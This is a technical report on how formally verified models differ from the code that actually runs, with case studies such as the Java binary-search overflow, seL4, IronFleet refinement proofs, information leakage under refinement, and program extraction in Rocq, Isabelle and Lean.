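# Gaps between verified logical models and the code that actually executes

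## What a proof about a program covers

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a computer program does what it should. Testing checks a program only on the inputs tried, while a proof covers every possible input. Over the past three decades, engineers have applied such proofs to compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries, aircraft software and the protection system of a nuclear reactor. But a proof is about a mathematical description of a program. A physical processor executes machine instructions, which other programs produced and which need still more software to run. If the description differs from what happens when the program runs, the program can fail even though the proof is correct.

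This section first defines five terms, using binary search as an example. Binary search is the standard way to find a value in a sorted array. It looks at the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats.

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do. For binary search, it could say that given any sorted array and any key, the program must return a position that holds the key, or a negative number if there is none. A logical model is the mathematical object (functions, states, transitions) that a proof is about, for instance a recursive function that computes positions with whole numbers of any size. A proof assistant is software that checks definitions and proofs written in it by people or AIs. Someone can state in Lean that the model of binary search meets its specification and write a proof, which Lean rejects if a step does not follow.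 Besides Lean, the proof assistants that matter most here are Rocq (called Coq until March 2025), Isabelle and F*.

The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. In Lean, the elaborate programs that search for proofs can have bugs without causing invalid proofs to be accepted, because the kernel checks every proof they produce. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, Lean's kernel is small enough for outsiders to reimplement.

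The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not show to be correct. The journal article *seL4* describes a small operating-system kernel of that name with a machine-checked proof of its C code. The article includes the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code in the TCB.

### The midpoint of binary search

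Binary search computes a middle position, mid, from lo and hi, the ends of the range it is searching. The obvious formula is (lo + hi) / 2, rounded down. For whole numbers, it is easy to prove that the program never looks outside the range. If lo ≤ hi, then 2·lo ≤ lo + hi ≤ 2·hi, and halving and rounding down gives lo ≤ mid ≤ hi.

Java's standard integer type has 32 bits, one of which carries the sign, so its largest value is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. When a sum exceeds that, the hardware keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which here amounts to subtracting 2³², or 4,294,967,296. If lo is 1,500,000,000 and hi is 2,000,000,000, the sum should be 3,500,000,000 and the midpoint 1,750,000,000. Instead, the computed sum is −794,967,296 and the computed midpoint is −397,483,648, which is not a valid array index.

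This bug sat in Java's library for about nine years. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the library routine, recounts in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that the same mistake was in the version that Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested in his 1986 textbook, *Programming Pearls*. Bentley's argument relied on the line setting the midpoint to the average of the two ends, rounded down, which it does for mathematical integers but not always for Java's fixed-size ones.

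A user had reported the bug before Bloch wrote about it. The report, dated 11 May 2004 in Java's public bug database (OpenJDK, 2004), describes searching an array of 1.1 billion bytes for a value in the last position. Hand calculation reproduces the negative index in the user's error message. The first five midpoints are correct. At the sixth, lo is 1,065,625,000 and hi is still 1,099,999,999, so their sum exceeds the limit by about 18 million and the program tries to read element −1,064,671,149. The bug can appear only in arrays of at least 2³⁰ elements, roughly a billion, a size Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s.

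One repair is lo + (hi − lo) / 2, which never forms the large sum. Bloch also offered a repair for C, but it relied on signed addition that could overflow, and the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined. He corrected the repair in 2008 after a reader, Antoine Trux, pointed this out.

Bentley's theorem is true. If its model had used 32-bit integers, the proof would have failed at the step 2·lo ≤ lo + hi, because lo + hi can overflow, and whoever was writing the proof would have found the bug then.

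### From intention to processor

The midpoint error occurred at one step in a longer process, which starts with what people want. Someone has to turn that into a specification, and may write the wrong one. For example, if a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

The proof covers the next link, from specification to logical model. This link can fail if an axiom is inconsistent or the kernel has a bug. Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs in one week of July 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model. The second, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) credits to Ramana Kumar, allowed a malicious program to get any statement past the kernel, even under Lean's strictest checking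 procedure. Both attacks needed code written to deceive, so they matter much more for proofs from untrusted sources than for honest work. For an ordinary verified system, the advice in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* to worry about the assumptions before the proof checker seems right.

A model can differ from its source code because the model has unbounded numbers and unlimited memory, and the code has neither. The code should therefore be a refinement of the model, meaning that the model allows every behaviour of the code. Without refinement, code can be insecure even when the mathematics behind it is sound. *Guarantees in Software Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of SHA-3, a highly regarded cryptographic hash function. Its most widely used implementation contained a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) that let an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

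A compiler then turns source code into a binary. The compiler may have bugs, but even a correct one may remove something the programmer needed. Suppose a program overwrites a secret key with zeros before it finishes. No later instruction reads those zeros, so an optimising compiler may delete the overwriting as wasted work, and the key stays in memory. The program's results are the same, so a proof that covers only those results still holds.

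The binary needs a runtime system (support code for tasks such as managing memory), libraries and an operating system. Any of these can contain bugs even if the verified part is correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with many generated inputs and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. The seL4 kernel relies on less other software because it is itself the lowest layer, but its developers still count about 340 lines of ARM assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code outside the proof.

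The lowest layer is the processor and its memory. Models of memory assume that a cell changes only when the program writes to it. Rowhammer attacks break that assumption by accessing some memory cells so often that bits flip in their neighbours. Spectre attacks exploit speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions it predicts it will need and leaves traces in its cache even when the prediction was wrong. Böhme writes that Spectre violates a security property that researchers had proved of seL4 five years earlier. This is slightly imprecise, because the seL4 proof of confidentiality covers only the channels visible in the model, and seL4's list of assumptions excludes timing. Spectre therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that secrets stay secret on real hardware.

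### Two different gaps

The chain contains two gaps that people often confuse. The first is between what people want and what the specification states, and no proof assistant can close it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. Specifications can also be hard to understand. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

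The rest of this report covers the second gap, between the logical model and what executes. The binary-search bug is an example. Bentley specified the right behavior, but his argument assumed arithmetic that differed from the machine's. The two gaps need different remedies, since careful reading and independent review help with a wrong specification but do little about a compiler that drops an instruction.

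On the second gap, Murray and van Oorschot conclude that a proof alone can never establish a property of a deployed system. A proof is a deduction about a model, whereas "This server does not leak keys" is a claim about the physical world, so evidence for it has to come partly from observation. For the same reason, no observation can refute a sound proof, and a successful Rowhammer attack shows instead that the model left something out.

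Murray and van Oorschot still see value in proofs. They quote Gerwin Klein of the seL4 project, who explained in 2009 that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C out of consideration, so an attacker has to look for weaknesses among the assumptions instead. That is a real gain, provided somebody then examines the assumptions.

When a program is generated from a proof assistant, the running code can differ from the model in four main places. Extraction automatically generates an executable program from definitions in the proof assistant, and may translate a definition wrongly. A code-generation override is an instruction to run other code in place of a logical definition, usually for speed, and that code may compute something else. A foreign function is code in another language that the verified program calls, so the proof can only assume what it does. In runtime substitution, the compiler, runtime,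 loader or processor replaces something in the model without an instruction from the program's author, such as using machine floating-point numbers in place of real numbers.

*Type Checking in Lean 4* makes the same distinction for Lean. You need to trust the logic and a kernel to believe a theorem about a program. Believing that the compiled program behaves as the theorem describes also requires trusting every override, Lean's compiler and the C compiler that runs after it.

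### What deployed systems take on trust

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys 32 verified systems that people use or can download. Most are software that other software runs on: eight operating-system kernels, operating systems and hypervisors (programs that run several operating systems on one machine), six compilers, and five libraries. Another seven control or monitor something dangerous, including military aircraft, driverless shuttles at a Paris airport and the Sizewell B reactor in England. Only a few are ordinary applications.

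For several of these systems, the survey traces everything the guarantee depends on. For HACL*, a cryptographic library written in F* that Mozilla uses, it lists nine programs, from the F* checker to the C library and Linux. Only two of them, HACL* itself and the C compiler CompCert, have been verified. Developers tend to compile HACL* with the unverified compiler GCC instead because the result runs faster, leaving HACL* as the only verified program on the list.

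| System | What it does | Part of what it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | compiles C for life-critical software | Rocq's extraction tool, the assembler and the linker |
| HACL* | cryptography | the F* checker, the Z3 solver, the translator from F* to C, and GCC where used |
| Hyper-V | runs virtual machines | the verification tools, Microsoft's C compiler, .NET and Windows |
| Quark | web browser | the OCaml compiler and runtime, the operating-system kernel, the sandbox |
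| Ironclad Apps | secure server programs, verified down to assembly | the hardware and the verification tools |

Teams from 22 of the 32 projects reported that they had to depend on unverified elements. That figure depends on what the teams chose to report, and Huang and colleagues note that published accounts favour successes. It also excludes hardware; if hardware were counted, the number would probably be all 32. Huang and colleagues found no AI or machine-learning software to include in the survey.

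Relying on unproved code can be reasonable. Quark's developers proved properties of a core of 859 lines and confined nearly a million lines of browser engine to sandboxes, assuming that an attacker may take over any of the engine code. They deliberately chose where to put the verification boundary, the line between code covered by machine-checked proof and code relied on without one. What remains in the trusted computing base (TCB) is mostly software that many other people also depend on.

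CoCon is a system for managing the reviewing of academic papers. Its developers proved in Isabelle that it keeps confidential information from people who should not see it. They generated Scala code from the verified core and wrapped that code in an ordinary web application. During the second conference that used CoCon, a bug in the web layer made possible the privacy violations that the proof was meant to exclude.

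Some teams keep the TCB small by omitting features. The developers of Verve, an experimental operating system, verified nearly every instruction at the assembly level, so they did not have to trust the compilers for their higher-level code. In exchange, they gave up exception handling, the standard .NET library and dynamic loading. Huang and colleagues judge the result unrealistic for production use.

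## Refinement: when running code counts as implementing the model

Proving that a model allows every behaviour of a program requires a definition of "behaviour" and a way to compare the machine's bytes with the model's numbers and lists.

### Traces and simulation

Most definitions start from a transition system, which is a set of states, some of them initial, and a relation listing which states can follow which. A trace (or behaviour) is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows the relation at each step. A state may have several possible successors, and specification writers use this nondeterminism to leave decisions to the programmer.

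Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, give the example of a specification for a clock that displays only the hour. Between changes of the hour, a clock that also shows minutes takes 59 steps that change only the minutes, which the specification doesn't mention. Lamport and Merz call these stuttering steps, and they write specifications so that adding or removing such steps never affects whether a trace satisfies the specification. They can then say that S₁ implements S₂ if every trace that satisfies S₁ also satisfies S₂. This condition, Traces(S₁) ⊆ Traces(S₂), is called trace inclusion.

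The comparison covers only what an outsider can see. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) gives the example of a queue. The queue's specification describes the sequence of waiting elements, but that sequence is internal, so a programmer can store the elements in an array.

The code's traces are among the model's, so any property that holds for every trace of the model, such as never exceeding a limit, also holds for every trace of the code. But a program can satisfy trace inclusion by doing very little. The basic specification of the hour clock allows the clock to stop, so a clock stuck at 12 implements it correctly. Lamport and Merz call this a feature. Safety properties require only that nothing bad happens, and a program that has halted satisfies most of them. To rule out a stopped clock, the specification must also include a liveness property, which requires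 that something eventually happens.

A program usually has infinitely many traces, many of them infinitely long, so nobody checks inclusion trace by trace. The standard method is forward simulation. The prover chooses a relation R between concrete states (of the program) and abstract states (of the model), making sure that related states look the same from outside, and then shows two things:

1. R relates every initial state of the program to some initial state of the model.
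2. Whenever R relates c to s and the program can step from c to c′, the model can go from s, in zero or more steps, to some s′ that R relates to c′.

By induction, the model can then follow the program for as long as the program runs. The model takes zero steps when the program does something internal, such as acquiring a lock, and several when one instruction completes several abstract actions. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, give an example whose relation requires only that the program's message queues hold the same messages as the model's. So if the model's queues never exceed their capacity, the program's don't either.

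People who work on compilers often call a proof in the other direction a "forward simulation". It shows that the compiled code matches each step of the source program. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy explains that this direction is easier to prove and is enough when both languages are deterministic. If the compiled code could behave in two ways, proving that one is correct would not show that the other is.

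### Refinement mappings

In principle, the abstract state that corresponds to a program's state at some moment could depend on the program's entire trace, including its future. Abadi and Lamport studied the easier case in which the abstract state is a function of the current concrete state. They call this function a refinement mapping if it maps every program step to a model step or a stuttering step, and every trace the program allows to a trace the model allows. Proving safety properties then requires reasoning only about single states and pairs of states.

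Lamport and Merz use the example of a system that receives integers one at a time and outputs the average so far. Specification A stores the count and sum of the inputs. Specification B stores the whole list of inputs. To show that B implements A, they map the list to its length and its total, leaving out the last item if the system has not yet responded to it. After the inputs 3 and −2, B holds the list ⟨3, −2⟩. The mapping gives a count of 2 and a sum of 1, and both specifications output ½.

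The step condition is false as it stands. The definition of a step allows the list to contain a value that isn't a number, and the sum of such a list could be anything. B never reaches such a state, but the proof needs an invariant to rule it out. An invariant is a property that holds initially and that every step preserves. Part of the invariant here is that the list contains only integers. Much of the work in real refinement proofs is finding invariants.

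Sometimes the model's traces include all of the program's, but no refinement mapping exists. Abadi and Lamport describe three such cases:

- The model may remember something that the program has forgotten. For example, the model keeps a full clock value and displays only its last bit, while the program just alternates between 0 and 1.
- The model may choose earlier than the program does. A model could pick ten random values before displaying any of them, when the program picks each value as it displays it.
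- The model may need more steps, such as counting single seconds when the program counts ten at a time.

The remedy is to add variables that exist only for the proof and do not change the visible behaviour. A history variable records the past, and a prophecy variable predicts a future choice. Abadi and Lamport proved that, under three technical conditions, adding such variables always makes a mapping possible. For safety properties, careful specification is enough to meet the conditions. Manolios later showed that a mapping always exists without those conditions in a different framework, which considers branching possible futures instead of single traces. So if a refinement proof of a safety property fails, the cause is more likely to be a missing invariant or a real bug than a limit of the method.

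### An 8-bit counter

Often the program and the model perform the same operations and differ only in how they represent data. Simulation then reduces to an equation, using what Tony Hoare called an abstraction function. Let a be the function that takes machine data to the mathematical value it stands for. The program's operation refines the model's if

a(f_concrete(x)) = f_abstract(a(x)) for every x that satisfies the invariant.

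Data refinement requires a proof that operating on the machine data and then interpreting the result gives the same answer as interpreting the data first and then applying the mathematical operation. It also requires a proof that the operation on the machine data preserves the invariant.

For a counter stored in one byte, which can hold the values 0 to 255, a(x) is the natural number x. The model and the code both add 10, but the hardware keeps only the remainder after division by 256. Starting from 100, both give 110. Starting from 250, the model gives 260 and the code gives 4. The equation holds exactly when x + 10 < 256, that is, when x is at most 245.

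It's tempting to declare "x is at most 245" the invariant and move on. But adding 10 to 245 gives 255, so the operation doesn't preserve it. It is a side condition, which has to be true each time someone calls the operation. Proof engineers say that they discharge a side condition when they prove it, and there are several ways to deal with this one:

- The programmer can make the code refuse to add when x exceeds 245. The model must then allow refusals too, or refinement fails at that point.
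- The model can count modulo 256. The equation then holds for every x, but any theorem that relied on the counter always growing is now false.
- Someone can prove a fact about the caller. If the counter starts at 0 and the caller adds 10 at most 25 times, the counter stops at 250. Now someone has to show that there is no 26th call.
- The programmer can use a wider counter. A 64-bit counter that goes up by one every nanosecond takes about 584 years to overflow.

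The last option is excellent engineering, but the argument for it depends on how fast machines run and how long people use them. The argument also fails if an attacker can set the counter directly, for example through a field in a network packet.

If nobody does any of this, the condition becomes an assumption. Ideally, it appears in the theorem statement, where users can see it. In the binary-search example, the condition that lo + hi must fit in 32 bits was not stated anywhere.

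### IronFleet and the composition of proofs

*IronFleet*, a 2015 Microsoft Research project by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, combines these pieces in a realistic setting. The team built and verified two distributed systems, which run on several machines connected by a network. IronRSL runs copies of an application on several machines so that the application survives failures. IronKV stores pairs of keys and values across several machines for speed. The team wrote the specifications, code and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with an automated verifier.

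Each system has three layers. For IronKV, the top layer is a 34-line specification of an ordinary hash table, with no mention of a network. The middle layer is a protocol in which hosts exchange messages. It uses integers of any size and an infinite table showing which host is responsible for each possible key. The bottom layer is the code, which uses 64-bit integers, packs messages into bytes, and replaces the infinite table with a sorted list of key ranges.

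Hawblitzel and colleagues connected the protocol to the specification with a function, PRef, that maps protocol states to specification states. They proved that each protocol step corresponds to a legal sequence of hash table steps. The proof needed the invariant that every key belongs either to exactly one host or to one message in transit. Another function, IRef, maps code states to protocol states. For this part, the team had to prove, among other things, that the receiving host unpacks the same data structure that the sending host packed into bytes.

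Many of the smaller proofs were data refinements. IronRSL has a table indexed by 64-bit integers where its protocol has one indexed by mathematical integers, and removing an entry must have the same effect on both. This holds only if no two machine keys represent the same mathematical key. Otherwise the code could delete one entry and keep another that is no longer in the model's table.

The two refinements combine into one, with the mapping PRef(IRef(s)). For trace inclusion, this is immediate, since a subset of a subset is a subset. For data refinement, it takes one line. Write f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the same operation in the code, the protocol and the specification, a₁ for the function from code data to protocol data, and a₂ for the function from protocol data to specification data. Then

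a₂(a₁(f₁(x))) = a₂(f₂(a₁(x))) = f₃(a₂(a₁(x))).

The side conditions combine too. The machine value x must satisfy the code's invariant, and a₁(x) must satisfy the protocol's invariant. Because refinements compose, the IronFleet team could reason about concurrency and bytes separately. Leroy used the same fact to verify the CompCert compiler one pass at a time. Verification still took a lot of work, and the two IronFleet systems and their libraries have 39,253 lines of proof for 5,114 lines of executable code.

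If one link in a composed chain is unproved, everything the chain establishes is conditional on that link. IronFleet's protocol treats each host's step as instantaneous, but real hosts take time to receive, compute and send, so their steps overlap. Hawblitzel and colleagues handled this with a reduction argument. If each host does all its receiving in a step before any of its sending, the events of a real run can be reordered so that whole steps happen one at a time, without changing what any host observes. Dafny checked that the code follows this rule. The 2015 paper gave only an informal sketch of why following the rule is enough, and left a machine-checked proof for future work. The sketch is convincing, but the proof from code to specification was only as certain as the sketch. The chain also depends on Dafny, the .NET compiler and runtime, Windows and the hardware, and researchers later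 found bugs in parts that the proof assumed to be correct.

Overflow is also a problem in IronFleet. The proof guarantees that overflow never produces a wrong answer, but a replica that reaches an "overflow-prevention limit" may stop making progress. This doesn't violate safety but can violate liveness, so the theorem that IronRSL's clients eventually get replies assumes that enough replicas never hit the limit or run out of memory. These are the same kind of side condition as in the one-byte counter, and here the system's operators have to make sure they hold.

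### How a correct refinement can leak a secret

Suppose a specification allows a program to output either 0 or 1, whatever the value of a secret bit. If a system can actually produce either output with either secret, an observer learns nothing about the secret from the output. A program that always outputs the secret bit reveals it on every run, but is still a correct refinement. It produces only 0 or 1, so the specification allows each of its traces.

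Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use a close variant of this example to explain what goes wrong. An ordinary property is a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in the set. Secrecy, however, depends on the system's whole set of traces. The trace "the secret is 1 and the output is 1" leaks the secret unless the system could also have output 0. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, that is, the collection of systems that a policy accepts. The requirement that the average response time over all runs stay below one second is also a hyperproperty, since a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

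Refinement removes traces, so it preserves the hyperproperties that removing traces cannot break, which Clarkson and Schneider call subset-closed. One version of secrecy, observational determinism, is subset-closed. It requires any two traces that look the same to the public at the start to keep looking the same, and removing traces can't create a pair that differs. Another version, generalized noninterference, requires that for any two traces there be a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. A refinement that removes the third trace breaks the guarantee. Observational determinism is therefore safer for a specification that will be refined, but it rules out harmless randomness that the public can see, such as the order in which a scheduler runs tasks.

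Earlier researchers called this loss of secrecy a paradox. McIver and Morgan reply that it only shows that refinement depends on which properties one chooses to preserve, and that traditional refinement doesn't preserve speed either.

Secrets can also leak through things that the simulation relation ignores. In the queue example of Sun and colleagues, the abstract version of "send" silently drops a message when the receiver's queue is full, but an insecure implementation returns an error code. The insecure version passes because the relation compares only the contents of the queues. The receiver controls whether its queue is full, so it can use the error code to signal to the sender, one bit at a time, even where the security policy forbids information from flowing in that direction. The same implementation raises a counter before checking whether the sender has permission, and lowers it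 again if not. After a refused call the counter is back at its original value, but a thread on another processor can read the raised value during the call.

Many models leave out timing. Sun and colleagues deliberately exclude it from what their observers can see. Cryptographers have to account for timing, and they follow a discipline called constant time. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) defines it with a leakage trace, which records the address of each memory access and the direction of each branch. A deterministic program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs have identical leakage traces. Ordinary trace inclusion doesn't cover leakage traces, so a compiler can satisfy a correctness theorem and still add a branch that depends on a key, as real compilers have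 done.

### Stronger guarantees

One could require equivalence, meaning that the program and the model have exactly the same traces. Specifications A and B of the averaging system are equivalent, since each implements the other. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) shows that a compiler must keep the set of traces exactly the same to preserve every hyperproperty. Such a compiler couldn't even replace a nondeterministic scheduler with a deterministic one. Leroy calls equivalence "too strong to be usable" for compilers. C leaves the order of evaluation partly open, and a compiler has to pick an order. It may also delete a division by zero whose result the program never uses, so a program that could have crashed no longer does. Leroy's weaker condition is refinement restricted to source programs that can't go wrong. The compiled version of such a program behaves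 only in ways that the source allows, but the condition guarantees nothing for source programs that can go wrong.

Researchers have instead strengthened refinement to preserve the particular properties they want. *Preserving Secrecy Under Refinement* requires that an implementation leak a secret only when its specification also leaks it. Sun and colleagues pair each step of the program with a step of the model. A program step may reveal something only if the paired model step does too, and the policy must either permit both steps or forbid both. In their two case studies, this took little more work than an ordinary refinement proof.

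Conoly and colleagues require leakage to be a function of public information. For a program that reads a username u and a passphrase s, there must be one function f such that the leakage is f(u) for every possible s. The function f must be chosen before s is known, because otherwise it could be a function that returns the passphrase. They proved that a compiler for Bedrock2, a language similar to C, preserves guarantees of this kind down to RISC-V machine code, but the proof does not extend to the processor itself.

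*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, by Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, defines refinement for hardware security modules, small devices that guard keys, at the level of the signals on their wires. The definition requires that the device do what its specification describes and that the wires reveal nothing more, even through timing. Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues later made this kind of refinement transitive, so that it composes as IronFleet's layers do.

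Other code linked into the same process can also undermine a verified guarantee. A verified cryptographic library may end up inside a browser with millions of lines of unverified C++, and an attacker who takes over the browser can read the library's memory. Abate and colleagues study robust preservation, which keeps a guarantee even when the linked code is hostile. Ordinary trace properties are preserved if, for every attack on the compiled program, some attacker written in the source language could produce the same trace. This condition is too weak for secrecy, because the source-level attacker can guess the secret correctly in any single run. To preserve secrecy, the same source-level attacker must reproduce two runs with different secrets, which it can't do by guessing.

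### Tests and standards

A test can refute refinement by finding a single trace outside the model, but it can also miss one. A tester who starts the one-byte counter at 0 and adds 10 twenty times sees nothing wrong, because 200 still fits in a byte. Trying all 256 starting values would settle the question, but an operation on two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ cases, which is too many to test. Because a test runs the real binary on a real machine, it can also expose problems in layers that the proof left out, as testing did with the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.

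Conformance to a standard differs from refinement because standards are usually prose, and engineers judge conformance by audits and test suites. To prove refinement, someone must first translate the prose into a transition system, and a faithful translation keeps the standard's mistakes. When Sun and colleagues formalised the communication mechanism in the multicore version of ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems that keep programs in separate partitions, they found two covert channels that researchers had already reported in the single-core version. An operating system that followed the mechanism exactly would have both leaks, so they had to change the mechanism before they could prove it secure.

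## Extraction: generating a program from a verified definition

A refinement proof connects a model to a separately written program. In Rocq, Isabelle and Lean, a model written as a function is already nearly a program, so the proof assistant can generate the executable from the same definition that the theorem is about. Leroy's team, for example, wrote the CompCert compiler in Rocq and extracted it to OCaml, a functional programming language. Extraction avoids writing the program twice, but without a refinement proof, the result depends on the generator translating the definition correctly, and most users rely on a generator that nobody has verified.

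### What Rocq does to a division function

The manual that Debian distributes with Coq 8.20 has a chapter on extraction by Jean-Christophe Filliâtre and Pierre Letouzey. Its main example is eucl_dev, which divides one natural number by another. In words, its type is:

For every b, given a proof that b > 0, and for every a, there are a quotient q and a remainder r, with proofs that a = q·b + r and r < b.

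This theorem is also the type of a function. Proofs in Rocq are data that functions can accept and return, so eucl_dev takes three arguments (b, a proof that b > 0, and a) and returns two numbers with two proofs attached.

The first step of extraction is erasure, which removes types and proofs. This is safe because Rocq's typing rules prevent a number or other ordinary value from depending on which proof a function received, as Dima explains in *Compiling Lean programs with Rocq's extraction pipeline* (2025). After erasure, eucl_dev takes two numbers and returns two numbers. In the manual's example, it takes 173 and 15 and returns 11 and 8.

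Extraction sometimes has to replace a proof with a placeholder, usually written □ ("box"), rather than delete it. Suppose a function's only argument is a proof. If extraction deleted that argument, the result would no longer be a function, and OCaml would evaluate the function's body immediately, perhaps in a case the proof had ruled out.

The second step is to find OCaml types for the erased program. *Verified Extraction and Type-Checking for Coq in Coq* (Arends, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns a boolean when its input is zero and a number otherwise. Rocq allows this function, but OCaml has no ordinary type for it. Extraction therefore wraps both results in Obj.magic, an OCaml function that gives a value any type the context requires, without a check. According to *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021), Letouzey's method infers a type for the erased program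 and inserts such a cast wherever that type differs from the one extraction expects. Casts are rare in ordinary code, and eucl_dev needs none.

Extraction then simplifies the program, changes any names that OCaml's syntax doesn't allow, and prints the result as text. The OCaml compiler turns this text into a binary, as it would any other OCaml program.

Christine Paulin-Mohring introduced extraction in 1989, and the modern version comes from Letouzey's 2004 thesis. Letouzey proved on paper that erasure preserves a program's results. The proof covers the method but not the code that implements it, which has changed since. Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau note in *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* (2024) that the thesis is still the last theoretical account of extraction.

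### Isabelle and Lean

Programs in Isabelle's logic don't contain proofs, so its code generator has none to erase. Florian Haftmann and Tobias Nipkow designed it around equations. A user proves, for example, that adding one element to a list increases its length by one. The generator prints this equation as a clause of a function in Standard ML, OCaml, Haskell or Scala. Each step of the running program replaces an expression with one proved equal to it, so any answer the program returns is correct. But it may never return one, because a true equation can still produce a program that runs forever. For example, f(x) = f(x) is true of every function, but a program that follows it calls itself endlessly.

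Lean has a full compiler, and Dima describes its stages. The first removes proofs and turns each definition into a sequence of simple operations, which the compiler optimises by specialising functions and dropping unused arguments. The next adds reference counting, in which every object in memory carries a count of the references to it. If the count is one, the program can overwrite the object instead of copying it. This makes array updates fast even though Lean's values are logically immutable. The last stage generates C code, which GCC or Clang compiles.

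All this optimisation adds code that could be wrong. If the compiler counted one reference too few, the program could overwrite data it still needed, and no theorem about the original function would rule this out. A mismatch between theorem and program can also arise because Lean's compiler gets each recursive function as the programmer wrote it, while the kernel gets a translation into a more primitive form whose termination is easy to check. Theorems are about the kernel's version. For most functions, Lean proves that this version satisfies the equations the programmer wrote, which makes a mismatch less likely.

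### How correct definitions become faulty programs

Some extraction failures are obvious because the generated code does not compile. This happened when the developers of MetaCoq, a formalisation of Rocq inside Rocq, first extracted their verified type checker to OCaml, and they had to rewrite their definitions. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) attributes the failure to a limitation in how extraction handled some functions with dependent types. Errors in programs that do compile matter more, because users can run those programs and be harmed by them.

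Evaluation order can cause a gap between a verified definition and the extracted program, because it doesn't affect an expression's value in the logic but can determine whether the program finishes. For example, Lean has a function cond(c, x, y) that returns x if c is true and y otherwise. Lean evaluates a function's arguments before calling it, so an ordinary call to cond would compute both x and y. A recursive function that used cond to test whether to stop would make its next recursive call anyway, and never finish. Lean's developers avoid this by marking cond so that the compiler replaces each call with the function's body, which evaluates only one branch. Rocq's extraction does the same with the boolean operations "and" and "or". Dima had to reproduce Lean's treatment when translating Lean programs for another compiler, as must anyone else who writes a new back end.

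Unverified callers are a bigger problem, because erasure removes the conditions that protected the function. The OCaml version of eucl_dev accepts b = 0. The algorithm subtracts b from a until the remainder is smaller than b, and subtracting 0 changes nothing, so the function calls itself with the same arguments until it runs out of memory. The theorem is still true, since it never covered b = 0. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) gives a similar example, where a Rocq type combines a number with a proof about it. Only the number remains after extraction, so OCaml code can supply 11 where the proof would have excluded it and reach cases that should be impossible.

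Careful callers can check numbers before passing them, but functions are harder to check. Arends presents an example from Forster and colleagues, a verified function called assumes_pure that takes a function f from the caller and calls it twice. If one call returns true, the program builds a function; otherwise it builds the number 0. If the other call returns true, the program applies what it built as a function; otherwise it ignores it. In Rocq, f must give the same answer both times, so the program never applies a number as if it were a function.

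An OCaml programmer can use a mutable variable to write an f that returns false the first time and true after that. In practice OCaml evaluates the last argument of a call first, so the program builds 0, tries to apply it as a function, and crashes with a segmentation fault (an access to forbidden memory). With the opposite order, this f would not cause a crash. OCaml's type checker accepts f because it has exactly the type that assumes_pure requires. The manual says that extracted programs should never crash in this way as long as their arguments have the right shape "from the Coq point-of-view", but OCaml's types cannot express that a function must always give the same answer.

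A Rocq user can assume, as an axiom, a function that decides whether any given proposition is true. This is consistent with classical mathematics, but no program can compute such a function, so there is nothing to extract. Rocq issues a warning and inserts an exception labelled "AXIOM TO BE REALIZED", which the user must replace with real code. Extraction erases axioms that only state facts, along with the proofs. This is safe if the axioms are consistent with the rest of the logic. If they aren't, someone can use them to prove that 0 > 0, and then even verified code may call eucl_dev with b = 0. Rocq also warns about axioms that only state facts, but leaves the user to check that they are consistent.

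### Verified extraction

Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau rebuilt Rocq's extraction and proved most of it correct in Rocq. They started from MetaCoq (now MetaRocq), which includes a precise description of Rocq's type theory and a verified erasure procedure. Their pipeline has five stages:

1. A plugin converts a Rocq definition into a syntax tree, a step called quotation.
2. Erasure turns the tree into a program in λ□ ("lambda-box"), a small untyped language with □ in place of types and proofs.
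3. A series of small passes changes the λ□ program until it closely resembles the target language.
4. A translator produces Malfunction, a language very close to one that the OCaml compiler uses internally.
5. The Malfunction and OCaml compilers produce the binary.

Choosing Malfunction solved two problems. OCaml has no formal semantics, so nobody could formally state that a translation into it is correct, but Malfunction is small enough that the team could define its semantics in Rocq. It is also untyped, so its programs need no casts.

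Each pass comes with a precondition, a postcondition and a proof that if a program evaluates to some value before the pass, it evaluates to an equivalent value after it. To join two passes, the developers prove that the first one's postcondition implies the second one's precondition. The proofs then compose, as they do for the layers of IronFleet.

The main theorem concerns first-order data, meaning data with no functions inside it, such as booleans and numbers. In simplified form:

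If t has a first-order type and reduces to v, and v cannot reduce further, then compile(t) evaluates to translate(v).

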